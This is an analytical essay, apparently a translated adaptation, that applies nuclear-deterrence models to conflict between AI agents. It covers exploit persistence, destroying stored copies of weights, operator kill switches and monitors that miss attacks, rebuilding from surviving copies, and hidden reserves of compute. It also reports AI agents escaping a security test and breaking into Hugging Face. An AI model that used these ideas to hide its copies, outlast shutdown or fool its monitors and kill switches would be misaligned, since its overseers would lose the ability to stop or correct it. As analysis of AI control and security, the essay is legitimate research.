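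Human-run defences are usually much slower than that. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) reports that after someone detects an attack through an unknown flaw, a fix takes a median of 9 days and a mean of 34. Users then have to install it. On those figures, a five-day attack would often be over before the repair arrived. A victim can instead switch off the affected program or disconnect machines from the network, losing the use of them for a while. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly an AI agent guarding its own sites would do this.

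An attacker can also hide the weeks it may take to get into a system, then do the damage in minutes. Dubber and Lazar imagine an agent that gains lasting access to a country's election systems, waits, and wipes the records eight days before the vote. A five-day attack therefore gives the victim warning only if the victim can detect intruders before they do any damage.

### What happens to the share f

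The nuclear model needs f, the share of the attack aimed at missiles, because a warhead that goes to a silo can't also hit a city. In the worked case, targeting missiles left only 900 of the attacker's 3,000 warheads for things of value.

If those warheads were reusable, the attacker could send all 3,000 at the missiles and then all 3,000 at value, so f would no longer describe a trade-off. The first strike on value, F, would rise from 900 to 3,000, and the victim would lose 95 percent of its value instead of 59 percent. Attacks per missile would also rise, from 2.1 to 3, so the second strike would shrink from 440 warheads to about 190. Because the attacker would do more damage and suffer less, the stability index would drop from 0.61 to about 0.15.

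This assumes that the attacker has time to do both in turn. If the victim shuts it out after d days, the attacker has only N × a × d attempts to spend, and the old equations return with that number in place of the warhead stock:

r = f × N × a × d / M

F = (1 − f) × N × a × d

With 1,000 copies and five days, the attacker has 20,000 attempts. Making two at each of 10,000 sites uses them all, so each attempt aimed at value leaves one fewer for the sites. An attacker with 54,000 copies, the rough ceiling worked out earlier for OpenAI's whole fleet, can make 54,000 attempts in the first six hours. That is enough for two at each site, with 34,000 left to aim at value. The trade-off is therefore severe for an agent running on stolen or rented hardware and mild for one with a large company's data centres behind it. It is also worse for an agent that has to keep many of its copies at home on guard.

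Even when compute is plentiful, the need for a route into each target brings back some of the trade-off between targets. The same flaw may give access to both the opponent's servers and the bank or power company the opponent depends on. Once the attacker uses it against the servers, the bank or power company may learn of the flaw and fix it. The attacker therefore has to decide where to use each route first, much as a nuclear planner had to decide where to send each warhead.

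### One repair can disarm every copy

Repairing a flaw stops every copy that relied on it. If the agent spreads its copies evenly over ten unrelated flaws, one repair stops a tenth of them. Missiles have nothing quite like this. The equivalent would be a Soviet discovery that disabled every American warhead of a certain type.

Some wartime evidence suggests that attackers run out of routes. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by Just Security, found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much less sophisticated within weeks of the invasion, as the initial technical resources ran out. But Just Security uses the case to show that operations lack skilled people. The case fits either explanation, and if the bottleneck was skilled people, it would affect a force of AI agents less.

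### When to use a weapon that spoils

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models the choice between using a "resource" now and saving it for later. A resource is a way to exploit a weakness in a particular target's computers.

In the model, a resource's stealth is the probability that it will still work next year if its owner uses it now, and its persistence is the same probability if the owner leaves it alone. The owner knows the current stakes but only the odds of future ones. The best policy is therefore to use the resource whenever the stakes reach a set threshold.

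Let x be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w a discount rate for future gains, which Axelrod and Iliev set at 0.9. The value V of the resource is then

V = x(G + w × Stealth × V) + (1 − x)(w × Persistence × V)

The first part covers years in which the owner uses the resource, gains G and may still have it afterwards. The second covers years in which the owner waits. Solving for V gives

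V = xG / (1 − w × Persistence + x × w × (Persistence − Stealth))

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die, where each year's stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. Suppose persistence is 0.9 and stealth is half that. An owner who acts on a 3 or higher has x = 4/6 and G = 4.5, which makes the resource worth 6.52. The value falls to 5.88 if the owner acts on any roll, and to 3.88 if the owner waits for a 6. If persistence is only 0.1, the best policy is to use the resource at once whatever the roll, because it will probably be gone next year.

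The equation for V also implies a simple rule. Using the resource is worthwhile when today's stakes are greater than

w × (Persistence − Stealth) × V

An owner who uses the resource gives up its future value. That loss is large when the resource has high persistence, meaning it would last if left unused, and low stealth, meaning use would probably ruin it. Axelrod and Iliev find that both conditions favour waiting, as do stakes that are rare but very large.

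They apply this to Stuxnet, the program that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Its persistence was probably low, because it depended on four undisclosed flaws and losing any of them could have crippled it. Its stealth was fairly good, since it escaped detection for 17 months. Both properties favour early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

### How long undisclosed flaws last

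For a long time, the best estimate of persistence came from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart 2017), which covers more than 200 exploits for undisclosed flaws, collected between 2002 and 2016. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Within a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile, which corresponds to a persistence of about 0.94.

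People in the trade disagreed even then. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes a dealer in such flaws who put their average life closer to one year and the maximum at three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset was small and possibly unusual, and that it measured how often flaws became public. That is different from how often a rival found the same flaw and kept it secret, which may matter more to two agents preparing to attack each other.

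In 2026, AI tools made finding flaws much easier. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of newly disclosed flaws in public records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Where the age of the code was known, severe flaws that had survived for ten years or more turned up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Such flaws had kept RAND's average so high.

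Separate groups also find the same flaws now. Douglas Bagnall (2026), writing on a security mailing list, estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the maintainers of Linux have added a note to their documentation that when researchers use AI to find flaws, several tend to find the same one at once, often on the same day. Both observations concern flaws that people chose to report, so neither yields a yearly rate that could replace RAND's 5.7 percent, but they suggest that 0.94 is now too high.

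Repairs have not sped up to match. Lbath and colleagues examined a sample of 1,417 flaws and found that the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the flaws that finders sent them in bulk. An attacker can use a flaw until the target installs a fix, so a rediscovered flaw may keep working for months.

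A fix can even create routes of attack, because once it is public, attackers can study it to learn what it repaired and then target everyone who hasn't installed it. Ablon and Bogart found that exploit writers needed a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Mythos Preview has built web browser exploits within hours, starting from published fixes. Starting from a fix is easier, but the difference in time is large.

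*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes how attackers might run out of routes of attack. An attacker's routes are the flaws it has found that the defender hasn't. When both sides searched only a small part of the world's code, they rarely found the same flaws, so the attacker kept nearly all of its finds. If AI lets defenders find almost every flaw, the attacker could be left with almost none.

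As both sides get better at finding software flaws, the number of routes open to an attacker may grow before it shrinks. Suppose a body of software contains 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds a share g of them. The attacker can use the flaws it found and the defender missed, which number 1,000 × g × (1 − g). This gives about 48 routes when g is 5 percent, 250 when g is 50 percent, and 48 again when g is 95 percent. The essay's author guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If both sides found 75 percent, the attacker would still have about 190 routes, roughly four times as many as at 5 percent. Two agents running the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, which would lower these figures.

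### Use it or lose it

Axelrod and Iliev concluded in 2014 that the more effort people put into finding flaws, the less each secret flaw will persist, and the sooner its owner should use it. For international affairs they suggest lopsided stakes, with values of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 equally likely. If stealth is half of persistence, the owner should wait for stakes of at least 16 when persistence is 0.94, at least 8 when it is 0.67, and at least 2 when it is 0.3, which excludes only the lowest stakes.

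This model covers years, but a crisis may last only days. At RAND's rate of 5.7 percent a year, an agent would lose about 0.08 percent of its routes in a five-day crisis. Even under the harsh assumption that defenders now close a third of its routes every month, it would lose only 6 or 7 percent in five days, which is too little to force it to start a war that week. Over five months, the faster rate would leave the agent with about 13 percent of its routes, which gives it a reason to attack early in a long rivalry but hardly any reason to attack on a particular day.

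Lost routes also matter less to an agent that can find new ones. If it finds two a day and each lasts 100 days on average, it holds about 200 at any time. Cutting their average life to ten days leaves it with about 20. But it can expect to have about 20 next week too, so it gains little by hurrying. The pressure to hurry is strongest for an owner who expects to stop finding new routes.

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* raised this question about existing stockpiles. It lists several reasons owners might still hold back: AI might not find the most valuable flaws, a future use might be important enough to justify the risk of waiting, and owners who expect to get powerful flaw-finding tools themselves might care less about their current stockpiles.

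The data so far show no rush to use secret flaws before AI finds them. Mosk compared firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that did not. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The chance that attackers were already using a flaw when its discovery became public fell by about 70 percent. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos 2026) cites a count by the security company VulnCheck, which confirmed attacks on 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI help in the first half of 2026, roughly the same rate as for flaws in general. A rush should have raised both figures. Spies who use a flaw quietly may never appear in such counts, so this is better evidence against a wave of open attacks than against a wave of espionage.

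If an agent's forces run the same software as its opponent's, and perhaps the same AI model, the opponent may well know of the flaw that gives the agent its route. An agent that fears losing the route can then quietly repair the flaw in its own sites, an option that a missile commander lacked. The repair closes the opponent's route without an attack, and the agent keeps its own route into the opponent's sites until the opponent makes the same repair.

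Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that their 2014 model leaves out the opponent's choices, which could add serious pressure to strike first. An agent that knows it may face retaliation can change its passwords, repair what it can and cut unneeded connections as it attacks. This would close many of the routes its victim had saved for a second strike. If the other side expects this, persistence falls sharply during the crisis, just as the stakes peak, and both changes favour striking first. The attacker can't close everything, however, because its own copies need the network to attack.

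## What replaces targets and kill probability

A nuclear planner aims at missiles because destroying a missile also destroys its warheads. An AI agent has no single part like that, so an attacker can target any of the things it needs to keep running. Each has its own kill probability, and losing one often leaves the others intact.

### What an attacker could aim at

Stored copies of the weights matter most in the long run. Only an attack that destroys all of them could eliminate an agent permanently, because the agent then can't restart once its running copies stop. Running copies are easier to stop, since anyone who controls the processors can end the program. But the agent can then load another copy from a disk, which took eleven minutes in Hyperstack's test of Kimi K3.

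An attacker could also shut down a whole data centre or cut its power. That stops every copy running there but doesn't erase the disks. It also stops the data centre's other work, which may include work for hospitals, banks or the attacker itself.

Cutting a copy's network links stops it from attacking outside systems or receiving new instructions, but it keeps running unharmed and rejoins the others when somebody restores the links.

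Access credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, are another target, since cancelling one locks out every copy that shares it.

Finally, an opponent could target the people and firms that keep an agent supplied. By persuading a cloud company to close an account, it could stop thousands of copies without hacking into anything. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave are among the companies that rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

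### Destroying every stored copy

An owner can keep copies of an agent's weights anywhere, including on unplugged disks. To destroy the weights, an attacker has to find every copy, and it has no way of knowing when it has finished, whereas a nuclear planner knew roughly how many silos there were.

An attacker cannot destroy every copy of openly released weights, because it would have to track down everyone who has one. Thousands of strangers may have downloaded Kimi K3 since July 2026, and some of them will have made further copies. An agent that runs on open weights can always get its weights back, although it may lose its instructions, records and accounts, which exist in far fewer copies.

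When an owner keeps the weights private, the number of copies is limited, and it makes sense to ask how likely the attacker is to erase them all. If p is the chance that the attacker finds and erases any one copy, and each attempt is independent, the chance of erasing all n copies is p^n, which shrinks quickly as n grows. If there are 50 copies, an attacker that succeeds nine times out of ten has about a 0.5 percent chance of erasing them all.

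The weak point is independence. The copies may all sit with one cloud company, or one employee may have permission to delete them all. Let c be the probability of a common-cause failure, meaning one event or flaw that removes every copy at once. If that doesn't happen, which has probability 1 − c, the attacker has to erase the copies one by one. The chance that the agent loses everything is then

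c + (1 − c)p^n

This formula was adapted for this translation, and its inputs are illustrative. With p = 0.9, n = 50 and c = 0.05, it gives about 5.5 percent, roughly ten times the figure for independent copies.

The table shows how the result changes with the number of copies. In the last column, the owner splits the copies evenly between two kinds of storage that have nothing in common, each with its own 5 percent chance of a common-cause failure.

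| Stored copies (n) | No common cause (c = 0) | One kind of storage (c = 0.05) | Two unrelated kinds (c = 0.05 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| 20 | 12% | 17% | 15% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

With ten copies, a shared flaw hardly matters, because the attacker has a good chance of finding them all anyway. At about 28 copies, the attacker is as likely to erase everything one copy at a time as through a shared flaw. Beyond that, more copies of the same kind add little protection. Going from 50 to 100 lowers the risk of losing every copy only from 5.5 to 5.0 percent, and adding still more of the same kind cannot bring it below 5 percent. If the extra 50 go into a different kind of storage, the risk falls to 0.3 percent.

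Truly unrelated storage is hard to arrange, since two cloud companies may run the same software and one employee may hold the passwords to both. Guarding the weights against theft also makes n smaller and c larger, because a company will want few copies, all under the same strict protection.

### Few large computing sites, and easy to find

Compute is easier to find. Large data centres take years to build, need planning permits and use as much electricity as a city, so Epoch AI can track them with satellite images and public documents. Its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

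The largest of these sites can each draw more power than the whole city of San Diego uses on average, which is about 800 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee about 946, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site has the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100 processors, more than half of what OpenAI was using everywhere in December 2025. At 32 H100s for each running copy of Kimi K3, that site could hold about 32,000 running copies.

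Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, and that Google alone had roughly a quarter. For an attacker that works through suppliers instead of software flaws, five companies could be a shorter target list than 86 buildings.

If an agent's running copies were spread in proportion to the world's compute and an opponent shut down all 86 tracked sites, 56 percent of the copies would keep running. In the worked nuclear exchange, 15 percent of the missiles survived. An agent belonging to a large AI company would lose far more of its copies, because most of them would be in the big sites. An agent running on stolen or rented hardware might lose fewer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents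 in operation at the end of 2025, so most of the world's AI hardware was outside the companies whose security gets the most attention.

Small models can hide in the most places. An agent that can run on a single processor, like the best self-copier in the tests by Air and colleagues, doesn't depend on any large site.

### When trying again doesn't help

In Canavan's formula, q^r, each warhead has the same chance of destroying a silo, so enough warheads will destroy nearly any silo. Repeating an attack on software often doesn't help in this way. If an attacker has a way into only one version of a program and a site runs another version, every attempt will fail.

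Let h be the unreachable share, meaning the fraction of sites into which the attacker has no working route, however often it tries. Those sites all survive. The rest behave like silos. The share of sites that survive r attacks each is then

h + (1 − h)q^r

This is another adaptation made for this translation. The earlier example of a five-day attack had 10,000 sites and two attempts per site. Suppose p is 0.6 wherever the attacker has a route. If it has a route into every site, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent survive, or 1,600 sites. If it can't reach a fifth of the sites, those 2,000 survive along with 16 percent of the other 8,000, for a total of 3,280.

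Doubling the attack to four attempts per site lowers the number to about 2,200, and ten attempts lower it to about 2,000, where it stays. The unreachable sites correspond to the submarines in Canavan's extended model, except that a submarine at sea stays hidden for months, while a newly found flaw could make these sites reachable overnight.

An attacker could easily mistake one situation for the other. With h = 0.2 and p = 0.6, one attempt at each site succeeds 48 percent of the time. A planner who saw only that figure and assumed that every site was equally vulnerable would expect four attempts per site to leave about 730 survivors, but three times that many would survive. This error makes a first strike look more attractive than it is, and only repeated attempts on the same targets would reveal it.

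If h is 0.4 and every attack on the remaining sites succeeds, we get the earlier nuclear case in which all the warheads aimed at one silo succeed or fail together.

Some evidence from monitoring suggests that software defences consistently miss some attacks and consistently catch others. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. This would be nearly impossible if every attack had the same chance of detection on every run. Even at 23 percent, the lowest average detection rate consistent with these figures, only about three attacks should have escaped all ten runs. Half of the attacks were therefore, in effect, undetectable by this monitor. The test measured only detection, but a defender has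 to detect a hostile copy before it can remove it.

### Attacks that need no target list

An attacker that can't find every copy might try to hit everything. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer 2025, RAND) assesses three ways the United States might do this, alone and at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened the country's survival. Most of these options would be useless to one AI agent fighting another, but the paper is one of the few attempts to work out what p would be.

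The most violent option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each burst sends out an electromagnetic pulse that causes voltage surges in wires and can burn out the devices attached to them. The pulse is very strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres below the burst, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Bigger warheads wouldn't help much, because field strength levels off as the yield rises. The bursts would also have to be spaced out in time to let the atmosphere recover.

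Nobody knows how many computers this would destroy. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field about tenfold, and a large data centre may offer similar protection. Long cables pick up more of the pulse than short ones, so the electricity grid would probably suffer more than the processors. Vermeer concludes that the effects are probably unknowable without setting off a real pulse. In the model, p could be anything, and finding out would mean ruining the power supply of the attacker's own country or another one. The attack would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond to it as one.

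Vermeer is almost as doubtful about shutting down the internet. Its designers built it to route around damage, and Vermeer counts more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over a thousand exchange points where networks connect. Disabling a few of the busiest could disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would keep working. Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses would inconvenience people far more than it would an AI, which could use the numbers directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine it had reached, and organise that work without the internet.

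The remaining option is to send programs after the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up processing power to deny it to the AI. The other, hunter/killer AI, would find the AI's copies and remove them. Vermeer calls both speculative, but thinks they have a relatively better chance of working than the other options. A hunter might have whole data centres while the rogue AI used whatever hardware it could get. However, a hunter with few enough restrictions to beat an unrestrained opponent may also be impossible for its owners to control, and restricting it might make it lose.

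Vermeer leaves local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, out of the analysis because they don't scale to the whole world, but suggests they would probably be better than a pulse where authorities can identify particular targets. The paper's pessimistic conclusions therefore apply mainly to an agent that has already spread around the world. Against an agent concentrated in a few known buildings, a government with the power company's cooperation might have a p close to 1.

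### Two networks that came back

Governments and companies have tried to destroy software running on hundreds of thousands of machines at once. They targeted networks of computers infected with criminal malware. No AI directed these networks, but the cases at least provide real numbers.

Emotet was a program that infected computers through spam emails and then let other criminals in. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how police in several countries broke it up in January 2021. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers. Foreign police, working with the FBI, gained access to the servers that controlled the network and replaced the malware there with their own file. The infected computers were already due to fetch an update from those servers, so police didn't have to attack them one at a time. The computers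 downloaded the police file, which cut them off from Emotet's operators. In April, police had the malware uninstall itself.

This is a clear case of common-cause failure. If the police had needed to succeed separately on each of the 1.6 million machines, their chance of getting them all would have been practically zero. They succeeded because every machine trusted the same source of instructions. A large team of AI agents could well have the same weakness, since a channel that sends a new idea to thousands of copies within seconds could also carry an opponent's command to stop.

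Emotet returned in November 2021. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that TrickBot, a separate criminal network, helped Emotet's operators by installing Emotet on machines TrickBot had already infected. The police operation had no effect on TrickBot's access to those machines, because that access didn't depend on Emotet's servers. TrickBot played the same role for Emotet as a second, unrelated kind of storage does in the table above. Recovery was slow, though. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) reports that the new network had reached about 130,000 machines in 179 countries by March 2022. That is 8 percent of the old figure, although the old figure covers a longer period. The operators had also changed how they encrypted and checked their traffic.

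Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and bank details, recovered faster. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) counted over 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months to mid-May 2025, when Microsoft and law enforcement agencies acted against Lumma. They seized or blocked about 2,300 web domains that infected machines used to report back, and the Department of Justice took over the central control system. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* (2025) found that Lumma's infrastructure was growing again within weeks, and that the number of accounts it targeted returned to its usual level in June and July.

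Trend Micro summarises an account of the attack that Lumma's main developer posted on an underground forum. The server was in a country where police couldn't seize it, so they allegedly got in through a previously unknown flaw and erased all its disks, including the backups, on two occasions. The developer's team then regained control and switched off the part of the machine that had the flaw. The developer had customers to reassure, so the account may not be the whole truth. If it is accurate, the police's p through that flaw was close to 1 both times and zero afterwards.

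Attacking the people behind Lumma also worked for a while. In autumn 2025, somebody published the identities of its alleged core members, and Trend Micro saw a marked decline in Lumma's activity as customers moved to rival products. But by February 2026, Bitdefender's *LummaStealer Is Getting a Second Life Alongside CastleLoader* reported that it was "back at scale".

In both cases, the first strike was very effective, but the attackers failed to eliminate the operation. They had court orders, cooperation from large companies and months to prepare, which one AI agent attacking another would probably lack. But the operators of Emotet and Lumma were human, and took weeks or months to rebuild. How fast an agent could rebuild depends on what survives and how much compute it can find.

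### Switches that owners control

An agent's own operators have the best access to it, and in 2026 several companies described ways to stop their agents in an emergency. OpenAI acted after its agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring system, which checks its agents' activity and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

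So the delay between a warning sign and a pause could be about an hour. In the earlier example, where each attempt takes six hours, a pause that quick would stop an attack during its first round. But the delay is counted only from when the monitor notices something, and Anthropic's test shows how much a monitor can miss. Axios reports that OpenAI says its current system would have paged staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but OpenAI made that judgement after the attack, when it already knew the details.

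OpenAI also wants to take people out of the process. The company told members of Congress about this work in a letter, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), and Axios gives the goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the activity being monitored, with wide variation. At that rate, the ceiling of 54,000 running copies estimated earlier for OpenAI's whole fleet would fall to about 45,000, so a side that monitors its agents closely has a slightly smaller force than one that doesn't.

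Other designs target credentials or chips. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to stop a single request, one agent or a whole company's account. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would stop working without a valid licence, so whoever issues the licences could turn off running copies anywhere. That would work only if every country with access to advanced chips agreed to build in the same controls and nobody found a way around them.

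Even a working kill switch may be designed to leave the weights intact. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models and cut off users. If the government ordered a shutdown, the company would have to preserve the weights, presumably so investigators could examine them. The bill covers companies that offer AI to others as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it wouldn't apply to someone running a downloaded model on private servers.

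All of these systems protect people against their own agents. Between hostile agents they also create a danger, because a switch that stops every copy at once is a common cause of failure that the owner has deliberately installed. An opponent that gained control of the switch could stop every copy without using another weapon. An opponent might also be able to silence an agent without controlling the switch. If staff have to pause the agent whenever they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, the opponent could produce convincing false alarms just before attacking. There seems to be no public test of how well these switches resist deliberate misuse, and Axios notes that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system built to evade them.

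### Why tests of p expire

The kill probability of a nuclear missile was uncertain, but engineers could estimate it. They fired missiles over a test range, measured how far from the aim point they landed, and put the result into Kent's formula. A Soviet silo was about as strong a month after the test as a month before. Strengthening it meant pouring concrete, which was slow and visible to American satellites.

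An AI agent has no such test range. If it tests a route on the opponent's real sites, it risks revealing the route. If it tests on a copy, the result is only as reliable as the copy, and the opponent can change the real sites the same day. Even for a copy, published tests give only a rough estimate of p. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on the AI Security Institute's simulated network, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for p of about 7 to 65 percent.

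More attempts would narrow that range only if the network stayed the same. Each update can raise or lower p at every site that runs the same software, and the change can be abrupt, as it was with Lumma's server.

Suppose an agent's test last month gave p = 0.6, and there is a one in five chance that the opponent has since repaired the flaw on all of its 10,000 sites. If the agent makes two attempts at each site, 3,280 sites survive on average, the same as if a fifth of the sites were unreachable. But because a repair would cover every site, the actual outcome is either about 1,600 survivors or, with a one in five chance, all 10,000, in which case the victim can retaliate with everything it has.

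A nuclear planner could largely rely on the average result, because hits and misses balance out across thousands of warheads. If an agent sends every copy through one route, the copies all succeed or fail together. With two unrelated routes into each site, the chance of finding both closed would be one in 25, if the agent has a second route to spare.

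## What replaces the survivable force

In Canavan's model, a missile that survives the first strike is ready to launch, so the second strike, S, is the number of warheads on the surviving missiles. An AI agent can survive without being able to do anything, for example if the attacker destroys everything except one unplugged disk that holds its weights.

Nuclear deterrence also required more than survival. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack, against the view of many commentators in the 1950s that a few hydrogen bombs on each side would keep the peace automatically. It listed six hurdles, all of which a retaliating force has to clear. The force must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy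 targets that may be in shelters.

### Four conditions for retaliation

For an agent, Wohlstetter's list reduces to four conditions, a selection made for this translation:

- At least one copy of the weights survives.
- Compute survives, or the agent can get some.
- A working route to the opponent remains.
- The survivors can tell that they should act.

A stored copy meets only the first requirement. It has no processors to run on, and any routes saved with it may have stopped working since. While stored, it cannot detect an attack or receive an order.

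A force needs all four conditions, so strengthening the one that is already strongest does little good. In the earlier example, an agent with 50 copies in one kind of storage had a 94.5 percent chance of keeping its weights. Suppose it then has an 80 percent chance of having compute, a 60 percent chance of also having a route, and an 80 percent chance that the survivors learn they should act. Multiplying these illustrative figures gives a 36 percent chance of retaliating. Doubling the copies and using two unrelated kinds of storage raises that only to 38 percent. Raising the chance of having a route from 60 to 80 percent instead gives 48 percent.

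The conditions can also fail together. An attacker that cuts the victim's network links blocks both its routes and its orders without damaging any copies.

### The second strike depends on time

Surviving missiles can't build more missiles during a war, but surviving copies can start more copies. The number of running copies that a victim can retaliate with t hours after the attack is

S(t) = min(N0 × 2^(t/T), K_s/κ)

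Here N0 is the number of running copies that survive, T is the time the force takes to double, K_s is the compute the victim still has or can obtain, and κ is the compute one copy needs. The first expression describes growth by doubling, and the second is the earlier ceiling on running copies, applied to K_s. "Min" takes the smaller of the two. The formula was built for this translation, and its inputs here are illustrative.

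Suppose an attack destroys 199 of 200 copies, the doubling time T is three hours, and there is still enough compute for 200 copies. Growing from one copy to 200 takes about 7.6 doublings, so the attacker gains about 23 hours before the force is back to full size.

The table compares this with other outcomes. It assumes, as in the earlier example, that each copy makes four attempts a day and that the survivors still have routes.

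| Running copies that survive | Copies that the surviving compute can run | Hours to reach the ceiling | Attempts in the first day | Attempts in five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no attack) | 200 | 0 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 13 | 500 | 3,700 |
| 1 | 200 | 23 | 180 | 3,400 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 50 | 370 |

Over five days, destroying all but one of the copies reduces the retaliation by about 16 percent, while destroying half of the compute reduces it by 50 percent. The size of the retaliation therefore depends mainly on how much compute survives, because losing copies mostly just delays it. The delay still matters if the attacker needs only one day to finish, since destroying all but one of the copies cuts first-day retaliation from 800 attempts to 180.

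T could be much shorter or longer than three hours. At the speeds given earlier for Kimi K3, sending the weights and starting a copy takes about half an hour, so one survivor would reach 200 copies in about four hours. Finding hardware would usually take longer than that. An agent that already holds idle processors, with the weights stored beside them, can start every copy at once instead of doubling.

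The formula also assumes that the attacker stops after the first strike. If the attacker keeps hunting for copies and removes each new one in less than about 4.3 hours on average, a force that doubles every three hours will shrink.

### How long compute stays lost

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit Amazon's cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and water used to put out fires caused further damage. Amazon advised customers to move to other cloud regions.

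Customers with backups elsewhere could follow that advice quickly, but restoring the hardware was much slower. At the end of April, neither region could support customers' applications, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year. K_s would stay low throughout any crisis that lasted days or weeks.

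The strikes also defeated cloud companies' standard precaution of dividing a region into separate data centres that back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the drones disabled two of the three data centres in the Emirates and impaired one in Bahrain, more than most recovery plans allowed for.

Fortune notes that the disruption still stayed local, whereas earlier software failures at AWS had spread around the world. An agent that attacks through the network is more likely to cause a worldwide outage. It may lock its opponent out of compute everywhere at once, but the processors still work, and their owners can recover them by reinstalling the software. A worldwide lockout that lasts two days is as bad as bombing every data center if the retaliation is due within a day, but it hardly matters if the retaliation is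 due within a month.

### Submarines, silos and bombers

The United States divides its strategic nuclear weapons among submarines, missiles in silos and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) lists 14 missile submarines, of which about 12 are normally operational, with around 1,000 warheads between them. The country also has 400 silo missiles with one warhead each, and 94 bombers. American planners have long considered the submarines the most survivable, because an attacker has to find them first.

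A hidden reserve of copies is the closest software equivalent of a survivable force. Running 200 copies of Kimi K3 takes 6,400 H100 processors, about 0.04 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a modest reserve could easily be hidden among everyone else's hardware.

Commanding the hidden reserve would be harder. Wohlstetter warned that submarines would survive well but receive orders poorly, because an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the sites that sent them. Every message to the reserve also gives the opponent a chance to find it or to send it false orders, as police did with the Emotet botnet. An owner could avoid this by cutting off contact, but the reserve's routes would then go out of date. If routes last 100 days on average, only about 3 percent would still work after a year, and the reserve would have to find new ones after the attack.

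Keeping a reserve running is also expensive. At Hyperstack's price of $64 an hour, one copy of Kimi K3 costs about $560,000 a year to run, and 200 copies cost about $112 million. Nuclear states face a similar choice and keep most of their weapons off alert. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 of about 12,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, all of them on ballistic missiles.

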